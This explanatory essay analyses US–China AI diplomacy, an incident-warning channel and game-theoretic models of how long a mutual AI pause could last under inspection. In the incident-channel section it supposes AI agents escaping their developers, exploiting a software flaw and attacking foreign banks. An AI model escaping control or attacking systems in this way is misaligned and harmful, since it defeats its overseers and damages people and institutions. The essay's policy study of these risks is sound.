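Trump wants some safeguards but not a slowdown. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. According to VOA, he also said "we have to watch it". The promise of joint guardrails is a change from September, when he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

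His officials have set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

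Other American politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

In calling for human control, Xi did not call for slower development, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new chip rule. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Chinese economist Cui Fan says the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage. Cui was speaking to a state newspaper, but Bessent's remarks fit his description well.

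Observers disagree about how hard China is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. However, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that sceptics of a pause point to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. An anxious rival may mistake a company's plan for government policy.

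### What an incident channel could reveal

An AI accident in one country can harm people in another before their government knows what is happening. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape and start attacking Chinese banks. The banks lose $2 billion if the US government warns China at once and $10 billion if it doesn't. An early warning could also stop China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliating.

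The channel could also gradually reveal something about how carefully each country's developers work. A series of similar accidents would suggest that a country had not fixed the cause. Even a patchy record may be useful, because Holmstrom showed that imperfect information about hidden conduct can help both sides.

But the government that had the accident has reasons to say nothing. Suppose warning China would cost the United States $1 billion in embarrassment and lost secrets, while being caught hiding the accident would cost it $4 billion. If the United States thinks China has less than a 25% chance of tracing the attack, staying silent has the lower expected cost, even though it costs China $8 billion.

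A warning could also give away military or commercial advantages. If an agent escaped through an unknown software flaw, a full report would reveal to China both the flaw and the model's ability to find it. News of that ability could also make a close race more dangerous, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. A government might therefore report the damage but leave out how its model caused it, which would make the warning less useful.

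Repeated dealings can make honesty more attractive. Suppose the United States expects China to share warnings only if the United States reports its own accidents. Giving a warning that costs the United States $1 billion then breaks even if it raises the chance of later receiving a warning worth $8 billion by 12.5 percentage points. This works only if China has some way to learn which accidents the United States did not report.

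The channel creates one new opportunity for deception, because a government that attacked deliberately could report that its agents had escaped. To be believed, it would probably have to share records of what the agents did, which both governments would normally keep secret.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A government can report only the incidents it knows about, and companies have often been slow to disclose their agents' escapes. A channel between governments would therefore work much better if each also required its companies to report quickly.

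### How long one country could pause alone

Talks and warnings leave both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like. In a proposal called Plan A, the AI Futures Project suggests that the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, then pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips, audit data centres and check that companies trained models only in places open to inspection.

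*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) sets out a test that such a plan would have to pass. It starts from the scenario underlying *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and adds a second country that is six months behind.

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. In Gan's calibration, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up, and it slows down as it approaches. In a simplified version where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, it draws level after

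*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months.

Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *δ* is 13.2% and *u* is 3.9, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If the same starting speed came entirely from its own research, it would need only six, because its speed would not fall as it closed the gap.

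A six-month lead therefore lets the leader stop for a year. If it spends the year on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for instance by building a defence against its AI. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it also finishes, the year of research reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

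Slowing down without stopping can be riskier than it looks. The common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* almost stops capability research, but it assumes there is no foreign rival. In Gan's model, a leader that followed the rule would lose its lead after about 13.6 months.

A rule that caps the monthly risk from the leader's own models can even backfire. It lowers the chance that the leader would cause a catastrophe if it had no rival from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous, so the follower reaches the same dangerous level while the leader is still there.

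### Why an agreement to pause has a clock

If both countries pause, neither loses its position, and both can keep working on safety. In Gan's calibration, a joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36 months. These figures also depend on the assumption about who ends the danger. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it is complete, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79%.

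Each country still gains by continuing in secret. In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country gets 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma with hidden action. Inspection can solve it if a country that catches the other cheating restarts its own programme, because a cheat caught in time then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

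If *p* is the chance of catching a secret programme in time, cheating has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*p*. An honest pause has a payoff of 2.5, so cheating offers no advantage once *p* reaches 32%. Inspection can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it.

Discovering a secret programme is useful only during the response window, the time between the programme's start and the moment it is too late to respond. For a leader that can restart immediately, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up, which is 12 months at the beginning of the pause. To have a 32% chance of finding a secret programme within 12 months, inspectors need a detection rate of about 0.032 a month, which means finding one would take 31 months on average.

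The window shrinks because both countries keep building data centres during the pause, if only to serve customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, the amount of research this computing power can support doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause can do four times as much research as one that starts immediately, and it needs only 5.7 months to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

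Inspectors must work faster when the window is shorter, and faster inspection costs more. Gan sets each country's cost at 27 times the monthly rate of discovery.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough inspection | Payoff from pausing, after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
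| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18, both countries would rather pause than race, which has a payoff of 1.0. By month 24, they would rather race than pay for the inspectors. Their preference changes at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months.

That date depends heavily on the inputs. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. Both countries might also race even when a pause would work, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

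Gan chose the payoffs and costs to illustrate the argument, and they are milder than the risks in the scenario he started from. With the scenario's own risks, restarting after catching a cheat is at first so dangerous that a leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of inspection deters cheating. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, but by month 10.4 inspection costs too much. The exact dates are therefore much less reliable than the conclusion that growing computing power makes an agreement harder to keep.

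Plan A's five-year pause would need ways to delay the agreement's breakdown. Gan suggests cheaper inspection, faster responses and an earlier restart. He also suggests requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, which would make an honest pause more valuable than cheating and extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Limiting the growth of computing power, which Gan takes as given, would address the cause directly, but companies and their customers would bear the cost.

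### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when two countries would choose to pause without inspectors or penalties. In their model, a country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and one that pauses has none. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −*C*, and in the harshest version, a safe defeat is worth 0.

Suppose the countries are equally capable. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Racing is worth less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6, so a government that considers a catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good will pause if it trusts its rival to pause.

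If the rival races, a country that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning and still suffers from any catastrophe the rival causes. It then pauses only if *C* is above about 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, both countries would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.

As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, caution is easier when the loser shares in the benefits or when luck matters more. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, a trusted joint pause would be worthwhile at a *C* of about 0.8.

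In this model, a country that "pauses" can still win the race to superintelligence, and its AI is then perfectly safe. The result therefore supports very careful development more clearly than a permanent ban. A real pause might also leave some danger, which would make it less attractive than the model implies.

The decision depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this fear has grown, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. Much of their evidence about governments dates from before the American and British institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Trump's remark in November that the technology "may be too super" is more recent and supports their view, but it is weak evidence of whether he would accept a slower pace.

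### Paying a laggard not to race

A leader might offer a laggard something in return for not racing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. Emery-Xu and colleagues' proposal to share technology with laggards or pay them would apply this bargain to AI. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the hostile laggard gambles only because it expects to lose if it waits, so such an offer might persuade it not to race.

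Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be used to quantify such a bargain. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries paused, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2 for each country. The leader then prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard prefers to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Without a bargain, the expected payoffs are 0.51 for the leader and 0.21 for the laggard.

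If the leader can tell whether the laggard has paused, it can promise a share of the benefits only on that condition. A share of just over 10% is then enough to make the laggard pause, and the leader's expected payoff rises to about 0.79. If the leader can't tell, it has to give the share to a laggard that raced and lost as well as to one that paused. The necessary share rises to just over 34% and the leader's expected payoff falls to about 0.58, though the bargain still helps both countries.

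The laggard may doubt that a victorious leader would keep its promise. Giving it technology in advance would be more convincing but would make cheating more dangerous. In Gan's model, a laggard that had the leader's computing power and was still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At his baseline cost of inspection, no agreement would then be possible. A small amount of help could also be worse than none, because it might bring a distant laggard just close enough to gamble.

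Sharing safety research avoids much of this problem. It doesn't speed up the follower's progress in Gan's model, and it protects the leader if the follower later continues alone. After the leader's longest possible pause, the chance of catastrophe when both countries finish is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In practice, some safety techniques also make models more useful, so a government would have to choose carefully what to share.

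### Cheating and the cost of inspection

The most common objection to a pause is that the other country would cheat. Gan argues that a 32% chance of discovery can be enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway at that level of inspection would have a 68% chance of going undetected. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, while a pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than a race.

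A government may therefore refuse the agreement if it doubts that its rival will calculate rationally. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. A false alarm could lead one country to resume development and the other to follow, ending the pause even though neither had cheated.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and its capabilities are harder to assess. Plan A relies mainly on counting chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find. A developer that learned how to do the same research with fewer chips could hide more of it, and inspectors would be slow to notice.

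Inspection can threaten a country's security. Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how to sabotage it or steal its models. Gan counts only the resources that inspection uses, not the loss of security. If governments gave both equal weight, the total burden of inspection would double, and in his example they would never agree.

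### Companies and third countries

Both models treat each country as a single decision-maker. But a company could keep developing AI during a pause without its government's knowledge, and the other country would find it hard to tell this from official cheating. A government could prevent some of this by using its power over companies on its territory, but it would need to see the models that companies use only internally. The US government's voluntary testing arrangements may not cover those models well.

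Companies also affect how quickly a government can respond to a foreign breakthrough. If private companies take one month to restart research, Gan's agreement lasts until month 14.8 instead of 18.9. If they take two months, it lasts until month 10.9. A government could prepare its companies for a restart in advance, but the preparations might look like cheating.

Third countries are a problem for longer pauses. Roussel and colleagues defend their focus on two countries by noting how concentrated computing power and talent are, but they expect additional players to make a pause less attractive. One of Gan's formulas gives a rough estimate of how long a third country would take to reach the paused frontier. A country that is a year behind the leader, relies only on its own research and has a quarter of the leader's computing power would take 12 months. With 1% of the leader's computing power,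 it would take about 31 months.

An agreement between the United States and China could therefore ignore small AI programmes for a while, but not for five years. The two countries could invite other countries to join, or restrict those countries' supply of chips. The formula assumes that the third country's computing power grows as fast as the leader's, so restricting new chips would let the pause last longer. It would also make countries with no part in the agreement bear some of the burden of keeping it safe.

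### Whether a lead buys time

Bessent's case for keeping an American lead has some support in the models. In Gan's calibration, halving diffusion through better protection of research would extend the leader's longest possible pause from 12 months to about 15 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, would extend the longest possible pause to 13.5 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 24%.

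A lead provides time for safety only if the leader slows down to use it. If the leader keeps racing, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's calibration is still 80%. Global Times reported that Trump said on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins," and Bessent has presented the lead as protection against Chinese models.

A larger lead also makes the laggard less willing to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an equal rival joins a trusted pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but a laggard with only a 12% chance of winning joins only if it would be at least about 3.6 times as bad. Gan similarly finds that if the leader expects 60% of the control after an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from pausing, and the agreement can last only until month 2.9.

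*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any country's lead short-lived. Others worry that a leader's AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would weaken the rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government act hastily in a crisis. Neither Gan nor Roussel and colleagues include the risk of war.

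The American lead could still help secure an agreement. China objects to the chip controls, so the United States could offer to relax some of them in return for inspections. The offer would have to be modest, because the more chips China had, the less time there would be to catch a secret programme.
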